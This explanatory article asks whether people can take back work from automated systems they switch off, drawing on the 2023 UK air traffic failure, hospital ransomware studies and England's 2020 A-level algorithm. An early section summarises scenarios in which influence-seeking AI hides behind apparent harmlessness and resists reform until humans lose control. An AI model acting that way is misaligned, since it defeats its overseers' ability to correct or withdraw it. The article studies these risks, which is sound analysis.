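# Manual fallback capacity as a condition for switching off automated systems

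## What past withdrawals are said to show about human control

Manual fallback capacity is people's ability to do a task at an acceptable rate and quality, with the records, tools and authority they need, after the automated system that used to do it is switched off. A hospital that can go back to paper charts has some, while a bank whose last manual clerk retired years ago may have very little. The idea is disputed in the debate over artificial intelligence because governments and companies have switched off many automated systems that did harm, and people draw opposite lessons from this. Some take these withdrawals as evidence that humans keep control of the machines they delegate to. Others reply that the withdrawals worked because people, records and older methods could still do the job, and that deeper delegation to AI will remove that fallback.

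### Automated systems and their withdrawal

An automated system is software that makes decisions or carries out tasks that people used to handle. It may use fixed rules, statistics or AI, so the term covers both a formula that calculates welfare debts and a language model that writes code. Delegation means handing a task to such a system, and the depth of delegation is the share of the work the system does. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of cancelled government software, uses a narrower term, "automated decision systems", for technology that helps or replaces human decision making. That term excludes programs that do a lot of work but decide little, such as payroll software.

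A withdrawal is a deliberate decision to stop using an automated system for a task. The nearest legal term in the European Union's AI Act is "recall", which covers "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system, as Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous machines. In an outage, such as a network failure, nobody chose to stop and everybody expects the system back, so staff can often wait. After a withdrawal, they have to find another way to do the work or leave it undone. A repair changes the system but keeps it in use. A replacement substitutes another automated system, so the task never returns to people.

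Withdrawal and repair can be part of the same episode. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. One of them, Fable 5, came back worldwide on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter to block a known way around the model's safeguards.

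### The gradual loss of control

A gradual loss of control happens step by step, as people delegate to AI and lose the power to steer society. No single moment marks the handover, unlike in the many stories about AI catastrophe that involve a sudden takeover.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early and influential essay on what might happen if nobody works out how to make AI systems try to do what people want. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes two problems. The first is that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that can be measured quickly, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and much less good at pursuing what those measures stand for. As AI takes over more of the reasoning in companies, police forces and legislatures, the measures improve but reflect what people care about less and less. The second is that training might accidentally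 produce systems that seek influence. These would be hard to spot, because being useful and looking harmless is a good way to gain influence. In this scenario, a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures among automated systems, and humans lose control altogether.

In Christiano's account, people can reverse course "for a while" by noticing a problem, choosing a better measure, and adding restrictions. Later, the job becomes too hard for human reasoning, and the systems that reformers want to change resist large attempts at reform. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Eventually society reaches a stage where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Avoiding that stage would take a large and possibly very expensive effort to reduce dependence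 on machines.

In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano separated two obstacles that the essay treats as one. The first is that people who have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees no longer have any other options. The second is that the AI workforce could stop them from undoing the arrangement. Over time, Christiano said, "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes." A society could face the first obstacle even if its software were perfectly obedient.

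*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI seeks influence. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well, it argues, partly because people act deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mainly because these institutions have always needed people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers who then spend their wages. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions need people less and are under less pressure to look after them. Oil states that live on resource revenue and neglect their citizens are a partial precedent. Problems in one institution are also hard to fix through another. If the state supports citizens who have lost their wages, for example, it gains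 economic leverage over the people who are supposed to control it.

Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, and of a process that may disable the usual means of correcting course, but they also write that it is "currently possible to intervene". They do not say when intervention would stop being possible. They list finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised among their open research questions.

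Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence because institutions need them every day, so human skill matters here for a different reason than it does in a power cut. Keeping trained staff who could take over in an emergency would make it easier to switch a system off, but would not by itself restore that everyday influence. Manual fallback capacity therefore bears on one part of the scenario, which is whether people can take back a task when they want to.

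### The argument from reversals

The counterargument is that people have repeatedly withdrawn automated systems that caused harm, so delegating a task does not mean losing control of it, and a society that delegates more can still reverse that decision. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began to produce racist and antisemitic output. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. England abandoned the algorithm behind its A-level grades in 2020, and Australia ended Robodebt, its automated system for detecting welfare overpayments. In each case, people noticed the harm, and someone with the authority to stop the system did so.

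The best catalogue of such cases in government comes from Redden and colleagues, who found 61 systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. More than half were in policing and justice. Not all were withdrawals in the strict sense, since agencies cancelled 31 after putting them into use, while 18 were bans or moratoriums that came in advance and 12 were projects that ended during development or after a pilot. The reasons overlapped. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical media investigation in 24 and legal action in 19. Redden and colleagues conclude that "our shared futures are not predetermined," but their study covers public services and makes no claim about advanced AI. They also stress how much work it takes to challenge a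 system once it is in place, as with Robodebt, which ran for nearly four years.

A search for cancelled systems cannot show how many harmful ones kept running. Perez counts both, using 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models from rival companies classified each entry under fixed rules. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 entries, and in 972 of those, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 209 came from institutions (companies, agencies, courts and service providers) and only 32 from a technical cutoff inside the system.

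These figures show that stops are the exception, which counts against the view that society reliably catches its mistakes. But the argument requires only that people can stop harmful systems, and Perez found no incident in which a stop was infeasible even in principle. In 506 of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but absent, there was no legal or institutional power to compel one, and legislators can create such powers. The feasibility judgments are less certain than the headline numbers suggest, since the two models agreed on them in only about 60% of incidents before Perez resolved the differences. The database also probably misses stops that came early enough to prevent any harm.

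A bigger problem with using the figures this way is that Perez counts a stop as available if some actor could press a switch or invoke a legal power, regardless of who would do the system's work afterwards. Most of the incidents involve things like deepfakes, defamation and misinformation, where nobody needs to replace what the system did. These incidents show that people can stop software, but much less about whether people can stop software they depend on.

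There is generally little evidence on what happens after an automated system is withdrawn. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) examines what failed systems leave behind. One of its examples is a hiring tool that Amazon dropped because it marked down women. Reporters explained why Amazon dropped the tool, but no independently verified account shows how three years of its scores affected the company's recruiters or its later hiring.

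In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) offers a more theoretical defence of reversibility, drawn from sociology. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so show society sliding towards disaster without organised opposition. Such opposition has occurred before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have more recently gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects paths to branch and sometimes reverse. But the essay also discusses lock-in, in which sunk costs and organisational routines make an early choice hard to undo, and imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology. Even where resistance gives a society the will to go back, people may no longer know how to do the work.

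### The fallback reply

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) comes close to accepting every past case while denying that these cases are a good guide to the future. It argues that an organisation may keep both the legal authority to shut a system down and physical access to it, yet find intervention increasingly difficult "because it lacks a workable alternative." On this view, human control depends on whether delegation can be reversed in practice, and a nominal right to withdraw it is not enough. Control can be lost this way even if the AI is neither hostile nor deceptive.

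Spelled out, the reply has four premises:

1. **Past withdrawals relied on surviving human capacity.** When officials or managers switched a system off, people with the skills, records and authority to do the work were still there.
2. **Delegation erodes that capacity.** The longer and more completely a system does a task, the fewer people can do it without the system.
3. **Nothing else can take its place.** Neither another automated system nor a newly trained workforce can fill the gap.
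4. **Deliberate upkeep will not save it.** Organisations will not maintain the old capacity on purpose, or will not maintain enough of it.

The conclusion is that past withdrawals say little about future ones.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction from the published work of different writers, some of whom would reject premises that others supply.

Premise 1, about the past, has the least direct support. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point, that even the worst regimes in history depended on people, who therefore kept some influence over them. Their claim is about states and economies, so it does not establish what happened when a particular agency turned off a particular program.

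Many more writers support the claim in premise 2 that skills erode. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the erosion to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less prepared its human operator is to step in. They apply this to people who supervise AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which automation removes the practice through which people learned to check. On switching off, Frimpong adds that "the absence of the system does not restore the human capacity it displaced." The loss may also begin before the system arrives, through what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect AI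 to take it over.

The nearest source for premise 3, that no substitute exists, is Christiano's remark about having no other options. The 2019 essay also gives a reason to doubt that more AI would help. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the checks on them will have to be automated too, and those checks may go wrong in the same way. This argument is about very capable systems, and it is hard to see how it would apply to a benefits calculator.

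Researchers disagree about Premise 4, on the failure of upkeep. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to disadvantage firms that insist on close human oversight. They also think limits on AI will serve mostly as stopgaps, since the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. But Sienicki and Sienicki say that independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures can make switching off easier. Mitchell and colleagues, who are also very worried about lost skill, recommend staff rotation, training and other ways to preserve it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points to economic models that treat fallback skill as an investment that an organisation might have its own reasons to make.

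Together, the four premises support only the conclusion that the success of earlier withdrawals is not a good reason to expect the next one to succeed. A person could accept this and still expect success on other grounds. The conclusion also needs all four premises. If past withdrawals went smoothly for reasons that had little to do with surviving staff, losing the staff would not make those cases a poor guide. If skills and records outlast delegation, the next withdrawal will look much like the last. A second automated system could let people switch off the first without taking the work back themselves. If drills and spare staff can preserve the old capacity, its survival depends largely on whether anyone is willing to pay for them.

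## What fallback capacity consists of and how to measure it

A manual fallback needs five things: people with the skill to do the work, enough of them, usable records and rules, tools and premises, and legal authority. Plenty of one does not make up for the lack of another. For example, experienced clerks can do little without case files, and even with the files they cannot settle cases if the law gives them no power to decide.

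### How a fallback fails when one part is missing

NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, has control centres at Swanwick and Prestwick. When its flight-planning software stopped on 28 August 2023, staff had to type in flight plans by hand. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), staff at Prestwick had terminals but used them only for very minor edits and had not been trained to enter a full flight plan. Staff at Swanwick therefore had to enter all the full plans.

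An organisation can also have skilled staff but too few of them for the work. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces?*, a study of ransomware attacks by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, describes the 2022 attack on the American hospital chain CommonSpirit Health, when emergency nurses at a hospital in Washington state reportedly called 911 because they were "drowning" in patients.

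After a 2020 cyberattack on another hospital chain, Universal Health Services, an employee told reporters that staff could not see any patient's files or history. Without these records, a doctor can still examine a patient but may not know about an allergy or last night's dose. Rules can also become unavailable. If the current rates of a welfare benefit exist only in a program's code, a clerk with the complete file cannot work out the payment if the program is off.

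The Universal Health Services attack also cut doctors off from X-rays and CT scans, and extra staff cannot produce a CT scan by hand. Across all the attacked hospitals that McGlave and colleagues studied, revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week. Premises can be a similar constraint, because an agency that has closed its local offices may have nowhere to seat the clerks it needs.

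Legal authority is the easiest part to overlook, because people notice it is missing only when they need it. A retired tax inspector could check a return as well as a serving one, but the result would have no legal force. Swanwick had a milder version of this problem in 2023. NATS found in its own investigation that company rules did not let the engineers on site fully restart the failed software, so a more specialised colleague had to drive in and arrived about an hour and a half later. The rule delayed the repair but did not affect the typing, and there was a good reason for it, since the specialist knew the system better.

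A headcount can miss most of these gaps. McGlave and colleagues found no change in clinical staffing at the attacked hospitals relative to others, even in weeks when the attacked hospitals treated far fewer patients.

### Off switches, overseers and backup systems

Fallback capacity is the ability to do a system's work after the system has been switched off. Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive, could switch off its systems but had little fallback capacity. After ransomware got into its network in the early hours of 14 May 2021, managers switched off all health IT and disconnected the national network from the internet to contain the attack and shut the attackers out. Staff immediately lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones, as Loretta O'Grady of the national newborn screening laboratory describes in *Oral and Poster Abstracts of the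 13th ISNS European Regional Meeting*. The shutdown did not give wards another way to find out what medicines a patient was taking.

Human oversight also differs from fallback capacity, although the same people may provide both. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines oversight as at least one person monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. These tasks all require the system to be running. Overseers typically fail by deferring to the machine, either because they trust its expertise or because they fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. Once the machine is off, they have no recommendations to defer to, and the difficulty becomes the amount of work.

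Swanwick's staff were well prepared to handle the software's exceptions, but there were far too few of them to take over its work. On a normal day, they typed in only the few flight plans that the software rejected, and NATS had provided terminals and trained staff for that number. An organisation can therefore have an adequate human in the loop and still have very little fallback capacity.

A technical backup is a second machine that takes over when the first one breaks. NATS had one in a separate room, with its own power supply and data feed. It ran the same software on the same type of hardware, because it was mainly meant to cover hardware faults and broken connections. Such a backup does not help when a system is withdrawn, because the usual complaint is about what the software does. For example, a spare copy of an unlawful formula for calculating welfare debts would also be unlawful.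 NATS does use different software in its most safety-critical backups, such as those for radar and for radio contact with aircraft, but it told the UK Civil Aviation Authority's review panel that the cost of developing and checking a second program was the main obstacle to doing so elsewhere.

### Four measures

Four measures describe how well a fallback works once all its parts are in place: its throughput ratio, time to start, endurance and quality.

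The throughput ratio is the number of cases per hour that people can handle, divided by the number that the automated system handled. At a ratio of 1, nothing piles up. Below 1, and with demand unchanged, a backlog grows at a steady rate:

backlog after *t* hours = (cases arriving per hour − cases handled by hand per hour) × *t*

Time to start is the delay between switching the system off and getting the manual method going. It can be close to zero if staff already do some of the task by hand every day, and it is longer if they have to learn. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* summarises a study of a trauma centre hit by a cyberattack, which found that junior surgeons who were good with digital processes had trouble adapting to manual ones, and that senior surgeons had to put extra effort into teaching them.

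Endurance is how long the fallback can keep working at an acceptable rate. It is limited because staff get tired, supplies run out, and copied data goes out of date. It also depends on the load, so a fallback that fails within hours under normal demand might last for weeks at half that demand.

Quality covers errors and harm. The quality of manual work should be compared with that of the system just switched off, which may have been bad. A clerk who gets one case in twenty wrong does worse than a good program, but much better than a program that gets half of them wrong.

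### The air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

Airlines file a flight plan for each flight through controlled airspace. For flights over the UK, the plans reach NATS through Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates European air traffic. The NATS software then identifies the part of the route that crosses UK airspace and sends the details to controllers' workstations.

At 08:32 on 28 August, a public holiday, the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then searched for the point where it would leave. Eurocontrol had added extra waypoints to the route, so the software accepted an exit point only if it also appeared in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates did not. The third was Deauville in France, whose code, DVL, did appear in the original plan, but there it referred to Devil's Lake in North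 Dakota. The software had therefore constructed a flight that left the UK long before entering it. Because this was impossible, the software shut itself down, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also shut down. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

Staff at Swanwick began typing in flight plans within the same minute. They had seven terminals and could enter about 60 plans an hour, while the software typically handled 700 to 800 an hour in busy periods. Based on the higher figure, the throughput ratio was 60 ÷ 800, or 7.5%.

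If airlines had kept sending 800 plans an hour, the backlog would have grown by 740 an hour and reached 2,960 after four hours. Typing those in would have taken another 49 hours. An office that processes letters could tolerate this delay for a while, but a flight plan is useful only before or during the flight. Controllers would have known little about the aircraft reaching UK airspace.

That backlog never formed, because NATS cut the number of flights. It had some time to do this, because the system that supplies controllers with flight data always holds the next four hours' worth, and they could work normally at first. But the stored data started going out of date immediately as aircraft changed speed, route and height, and staff had to type in those changes too. NATS told the UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel that at normal traffic levels its staff could keep up with the changes for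 only about two hours, however much data was stored.

The first restrictions took effect at 11:00, about two and a half hours after the failure, and allowed 360 flights an hour across the UK, roughly 75% of expected demand. At 12:30 the limit fell to 60, and two minutes later the last of the stored data ran out. At 13:00 the limit fell to 30, half the number of plans that staff could nominally type in in an hour. The low figure makes sense because staff first had to deal with a growing number of messages from neighbouring control centres about aircraft only 30 to 40 minutes away. The restrictions also could not hold back aircraft that were already in the air or leaving from airports outside Europe and its neighbours.

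Engineers got the software working again at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. NATS found no flight safety incidents resulting from the failure. About 75% of the day's planned flights operated, far more than a ratio of 7.5% would suggest. The stored data helped, and so did the short outage of about six hours. Staff also looked for individual flights that could safely go ahead, and let through 365 more than the restrictions allowed.

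So the fallback started at once and was safe, but it was very slow and could cope with normal traffic for only about two hours. It was safe largely because NATS had the power to turn traffic away, which caused disruption at airports instead of danger in the air. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, some for several days. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel estimated that it cost airlines about £65 million and that the total cost to everyone affected was probably £75–100 million.

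More staff could have raised the ratio. NATS calculated that about 200 extra people, on duty around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, could do 80% of the software's work by hand. It put the cost at £10.75 million a year and said so much typing would introduce more errors and make flying less safe. The panel accepted that this was not worth doing on safety or cost grounds.

The cost argument looks weaker than the safety one. The extra roster would have cost about £54 million over the almost five years the software had been in use, less than this one failure cost. But a single failure is a poor guide to how often to expect another, and the extra staff would not have prevented all the losses. NATS would also have paid for the roster, whereas passengers, airlines and airports bore much of the cost of the failure.

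### Hospitals forced back to paper

When hospitals lose their computers, they can send ambulances elsewhere but still have to look after the patients already admitted. The number of patients falls much less than the number of flight plans did at Swanwick, and the quality of the work suffers more.

The best evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?*, a working paper by McGlave and colleagues whose final version appeared in a journal as Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026). The working paper links 74 ransomware attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The main test concerns patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack and so could not have avoided it by going elsewhere.

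To estimate the effect of the attack, the study first measures the gap in death rates between patients in hospital on the day of the attack and patients whose stays ended in the five weeks before it. Some gap would exist even without an attack, because people who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those whose stay has already ended. The study therefore subtracts the corresponding gap at hospitals that were not attacked, in the same state but in a different hospital market.

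In the final version, Neprash and colleagues find that deaths in hospital rose by 1.27 percentage points against an average of 3.74%, an increase of 34%, or about 13 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. When they instead compared against hospitals that attackers would hit at least five weeks later, the rise was 1.40 points, or 38%. These estimates are imprecise, and the standard error on the lower one implies a range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. The working paper estimated increases of 20.7% and 36.0%, the lower of which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The working paper also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, which may mean that some patients who died in hospital would have died soon anyway.

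Patient numbers at hospitals hit by ransomware attacks fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract reproduced by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). That is a throughput ratio of about 80%, ten times the figure for Swanwick. The comparison is a little unfair to NATS, because doctors and nurses do most of a hospital's work even when the computers are running, whereas the flight-planning software did almost all of its task alone. Still, a high ratio does not guarantee good results.

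The study does not isolate the effect of working on paper. Many ransomware attacks caused little or no disruption, so the average includes hospitals that may hardly have needed a fallback. In the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, the working paper found a larger rise in deaths, of 1.28 to 1.87 points. But attacks can also disable scanners and drug-infusion equipment, so paper records do not account for all of the harm.

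Other hospitals were an important part of the fallback. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all of the displaced emergency patients, and the final version shows no significant rise in deaths among patients already in those hospitals. Something similar may have happened in England during the 2017 WannaCry attack. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals but no significant change in activity across the health service.

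But averages can hide serious harm to patients who need treatment within minutes. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, cites a study of cardiac arrests treated at hospitals near one hit by a cyberattack. The share of patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%.

In Ireland, the shutdown reached the whole public health service at once, so public hospitals had few unaffected hospitals nearby. Thirty-one of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy, according to the technology news site The Stack, which cited the official review. The review also found almost no documented plans for recovering from a large-scale attack. Full recovery took four months, according to a briefing by the US health department, HHS.

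Radiotherapy was especially exposed. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* explains that planning treatment involves large sets of images, and that departments had commonly gone paperless to manage them. Private providers were of major importance during and after the attack, so some of the capacity that mattered most lay outside the organisation that had lost its systems.

### Why outages exaggerate the cost of a planned withdrawal

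These unplanned cases show how fallbacks work under real pressure. An organisation that decides to withdraw a system, by contrast, can choose a quiet month, hire and train staff, print or export the records, and move one office or one type of case at a time. NATS's software failed unexpectedly on one of the busiest days of the year. With a few months' notice, NATS could at least have trained the staff at Prestwick.

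A planned withdrawal also usually removes less than a ransomware attack. An agency that stops using a program to make decisions can normally keep its database, email and phones. Ransomware may disable all of them at once, and some of the harm in the hospital studies comes from losing systems that a planned withdrawal would have left running.

Uncertainty causes further disruption. On 28 August, airlines cancelled flights that could have operated because nobody knew how long the software would be down. At 20:30, more than two hours after the last restrictions had ended, Gatwick was expecting four arrivals an hour instead of the normal 20 or so. Airlines and airports told the UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel that an earlier warning would have made a considerable difference to passengers.

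Routine maintenance gives some idea of how much planning helps. NATS reports that it had planned about 91% of the technical events that required fallback procedures between January and October 2023. Only two events all year delayed any flights, and both were unexpected failures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because maintenance is often short, takes place at convenient times, and seldom requires people to replace a whole system by hand.

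How much notice staff get before a shutdown matters more here than whether the shutdown is deliberate. Irish health managers switched off their systems deliberately, but their staff had no more time to prepare than they would have had in an accident. Researchers also know little about which preparations work best in hospitals. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) reports that a study that will survey doctors about what keeps care going during an attack received funding only in 2026.

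Outages make withdrawing an automated system look easier than it is in one respect, because people make efforts in an emergency that they could not keep up for years. At NATS, some staff came in early, stayed after their shifts or helped on a public holiday when they were not on call. The NATS software was running again the same afternoon, and American hospitals were back to their usual patient numbers within three weeks. After a permanent withdrawal, the fallback has to do the job every day, with ordinary shifts and an ordinary budget.

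## The A-level algorithm and the teachers' grades that replaced it

England used an algorithm to grade A-level students once, in August 2020, and the exams regulator withdrew it four days later. The teachers' grades that replaced it were available immediately because teachers had finished the slow part of the work in June.

A levels are the main exams that English students take at 18, usually in three subjects, and many university offers depend on the results. GCSEs are the exams at 16. Exam boards set and mark the papers, and the regulator, Ofqual, makes the rules that the boards follow.

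On 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams. Ofqual (2020) later told MPs in a written statement that it had advised holding the exams with students spaced apart, and had also explained the option of standardised teacher assessment and its risks. Williamson chose teacher assessment and told Ofqual to prevent excessive grade inflation.

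### How the model turned rankings into grades

In each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have got in the exam, along with a rank order of the students at each grade. At least two teachers signed off each judgement, and the head of the school declared the whole set correct. By early June the exam boards held more than 5 million grades and rank positions, according to Ofqual's technical report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

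Research that Ofqual reviewed suggested that about half of teachers' estimates are right, a third are too high and a sixth are too low. Teachers are better at ranking their students. The model therefore used the teachers' rankings but, in larger classes, not their estimated grades.

It started from the school's own record in the subject, usually over three years, and adjusted this if the new class had better or worse GCSE results than earlier ones. For each grade, the calculation was:

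predicted share = past share + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *q* is the share of this year's class that would reach the grade or better if the class did as well as students nationwide with similar GCSE results. The same calculation for the school's past students gives *p*. The weight *r* reduces the adjustment when some students' GCSE records are missing.

In an invented example, a history class has 20 students, at a school where 60 students took the subject in the previous three years. All of them have GCSE records, so *r* is 1. This year's class did slightly better at GCSE, which adds five percentage points at grades A, B and C.

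| Grade or better | Past students | After GCSE adjustment | Model: students out of 20 | Teachers: students out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| A | 20% | 25% | 5 | 7 |
| B | 50% | 55% | 11 | 14 |
| C | 80% | 85% | 17 | 19 |
| D | 95% | 95% | 19 | 20 |
| E | 100% | 100% | 20 | 20 |

The teachers put seven students at A or above, but the model allows only five, so the students ranked sixth and seventh drop from an A to a B. Three students drop from B to C and two from C to D. The teachers gave the last-ranked student a D, but the model gives that student an E because one in 20 of the school's past students got an E. Eight of the 20 grades fall and none rise. The sixth student's own work could have affected the result only if it had led the teachers to rank that student higher.

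The exam boards then placed all students on a national scale and set the grade boundaries to match a national prediction, which could change the grades of students close to a boundary.

Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor guide to the next student's grade. It measured class size by the harmonic mean, a type of average, of the number of current students and the total number of past students. Below 5, students got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the model blended the teachers' grades with the statistics, and above 15 it used the statistics alone. The invented class scores 30. A class of three with nine past students would score 4.5 and keep its teachers' grades.

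Going by 2019 entries, teachers' grades carried some weight in roughly a fifth of A-level results. The rule also favoured private schools, because their classes are often small. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

### How many grades fell

According to Ofqual's technical account, the model lowered 39.1% of A-level grades, with 35.6% falling by exactly one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. Some published accounts give the total of about 39%, while others give about 36%, which covers only the grades that fell by one. Another 58.7% of grades stayed the same, and about 2% rose. There were 718,276 entries, so the model lowered around 281,000 grades. The average student had 2.6 entries, so the share of students who had at least one grade lowered was almost certainly higher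 than 39%.

Many of the teachers' grades were probably too generous, so lowering a grade did not necessarily make it wrong. Even after the cuts, 27.6% of grades were A or above, up from 25.2% in 2019. But nobody could tell which of the lowered grades were wrong. When Ofqual tried the model on 2019 data, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entrants in a subject, it predicted more than 90% of students' grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 subjects. However, Ofqual assumed in this test that teachers' rankings would be correct, and a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

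Just before results day, Cuthbert (2020), an emeritus professor of higher education management, objected to the principle of the model in *A-Levels 2020*, arguing that it made classmates compete for a limited number of grades and judged them on the merits of earlier students at their school. Ofqual had expected some injustices of this kind, particularly for bright students at schools with weak past results. It estimated that these affected about 0.2% of grades and relied on appeals to correct them.

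### From results day to withdrawal

Students received their results on Thursday 13 August. Scotland had published grades from a similar model on 4 August and had already gone back to teachers' grades. *Confirmed*, Whieldon's news report on the reversal, describes how Williamson insisted on Saturday that there would be "no U-turn", while Ofqual published guidance on appeals and then took it down. On the morning of Monday 17 August, Wales and Northern Ireland announced that they too would use teachers' grades.

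England followed later that day. *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (Taylor, 2020) announced that every student would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's grade. The exam boards also updated the GCSE results, which covered almost 4.8 million entries, in time for their planned release on 20 August.

They could do this because they already had a teacher's grade for every student the model had graded. Choosing the higher of two stored grades requires no new marking, staff or training. Heads had vouched for the teachers' grades in June. Ofqual also had the authority to make the switch, because its own regulatory requirements had put the model into force. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), the guidance that followed, applied the switch to A-level results that students had already received.

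But the four days understate how long people needed to do the model's work. Schools took about two months, from early April to early June, to produce the grades, and in August the boards only had to publish them.

Ofqual also had the grades partly by luck. It asked for them while it was still choosing a model, and the model it chose needed them only for smaller classes. Dennis Sherwood, an analyst whom Cuthbert quotes, suggested that it would have been more honest for exam boards to tell each school how many of each grade it could have and ask which students should get them. If Ofqual had taken that approach, it would have had no complete set of teachers' grades to fall back on.

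Vocational results took longer to revise when the stored grades were harder to use. The announcement on 17 August left out BTECs, the work-related qualifications that the exam board Pearson runs, but within three days Pearson had decided to revise its results too. According to Ofqual's guidance, boards with teachers' grades for whole qualifications were able to recalculate and issue results on time. Boards with more complex methods needed longer, and BTEC students had to wait. The comparison is rough because the courses differ in other ways, but it supports the view that the stored grades made the A-level switch so fast.

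### What the teachers' grades cost

Teachers' estimates were a second-best substitute for the original method, exams. There was not enough time to hold and mark exams between 13 August and the start of the university year. Exam boards also had no marks from earlier papers to use, because recent reforms had moved all the formal exams to the end of the course. Ofqual ran exams that autumn for students who wanted them. But schools had been closed for months, and Ofqual told MPs that many students had effectively lost this option because university places had not been held open.

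The most obvious cost was higher grades:

| Share of A-level grades | 2019 exams | 2020 model | 2020 teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| A or above | 25.2% | 27.6% | 37.7% |
| B or above | 51.1% | 53.8% | 64.9% |

The final results were slightly higher still, because students kept the model's grade where it was better. For comparison, the share at A or above had changed by only about one percentage point between 2018 and 2019.

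The increase was also uneven. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day, but some schools were more generous than others, and the switch removed the only check on this. A student at a strict school was now disadvantaged against an equally able student at a lenient one. The model had reduced that unfairness in larger classes but had created the unfairness that Cuthbert described. Nobody can say which set of grades was more accurate, because the students never sat the exams.

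Universities had made their offers expecting fairly normal results. They spent four days turning applicants down and filling places using the model's grades, and then many more students met the conditions under the teachers' grades. Ofqual could do little more in its guidance than tell affected students to contact the university. In its statement to MPs, it acknowledged that the episode had disrupted admissions and would affect the following year's students, who would be competing for the same opportunities.

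### If Ofqual had collected only rankings

The algorithm could not have run without teachers' rankings, which it used to decide who got which grade. If Ofqual had collected only those rankings, ministers would have had several options on 17 August, all worse than the one they chose.

They could have kept the results and allowed more appeals. But schools might have had to argue over as many as 281,000 A-level grades just as they prepared to reopen, and Williamson had already concluded that appeals could not fix the inconsistencies. Ofqual could have quickly lowered the national grade boundaries instead, but students' grades would still have depended on their school's past results. Taylor later told MPs that a better algorithm would not have made the outcome significantly more acceptable.

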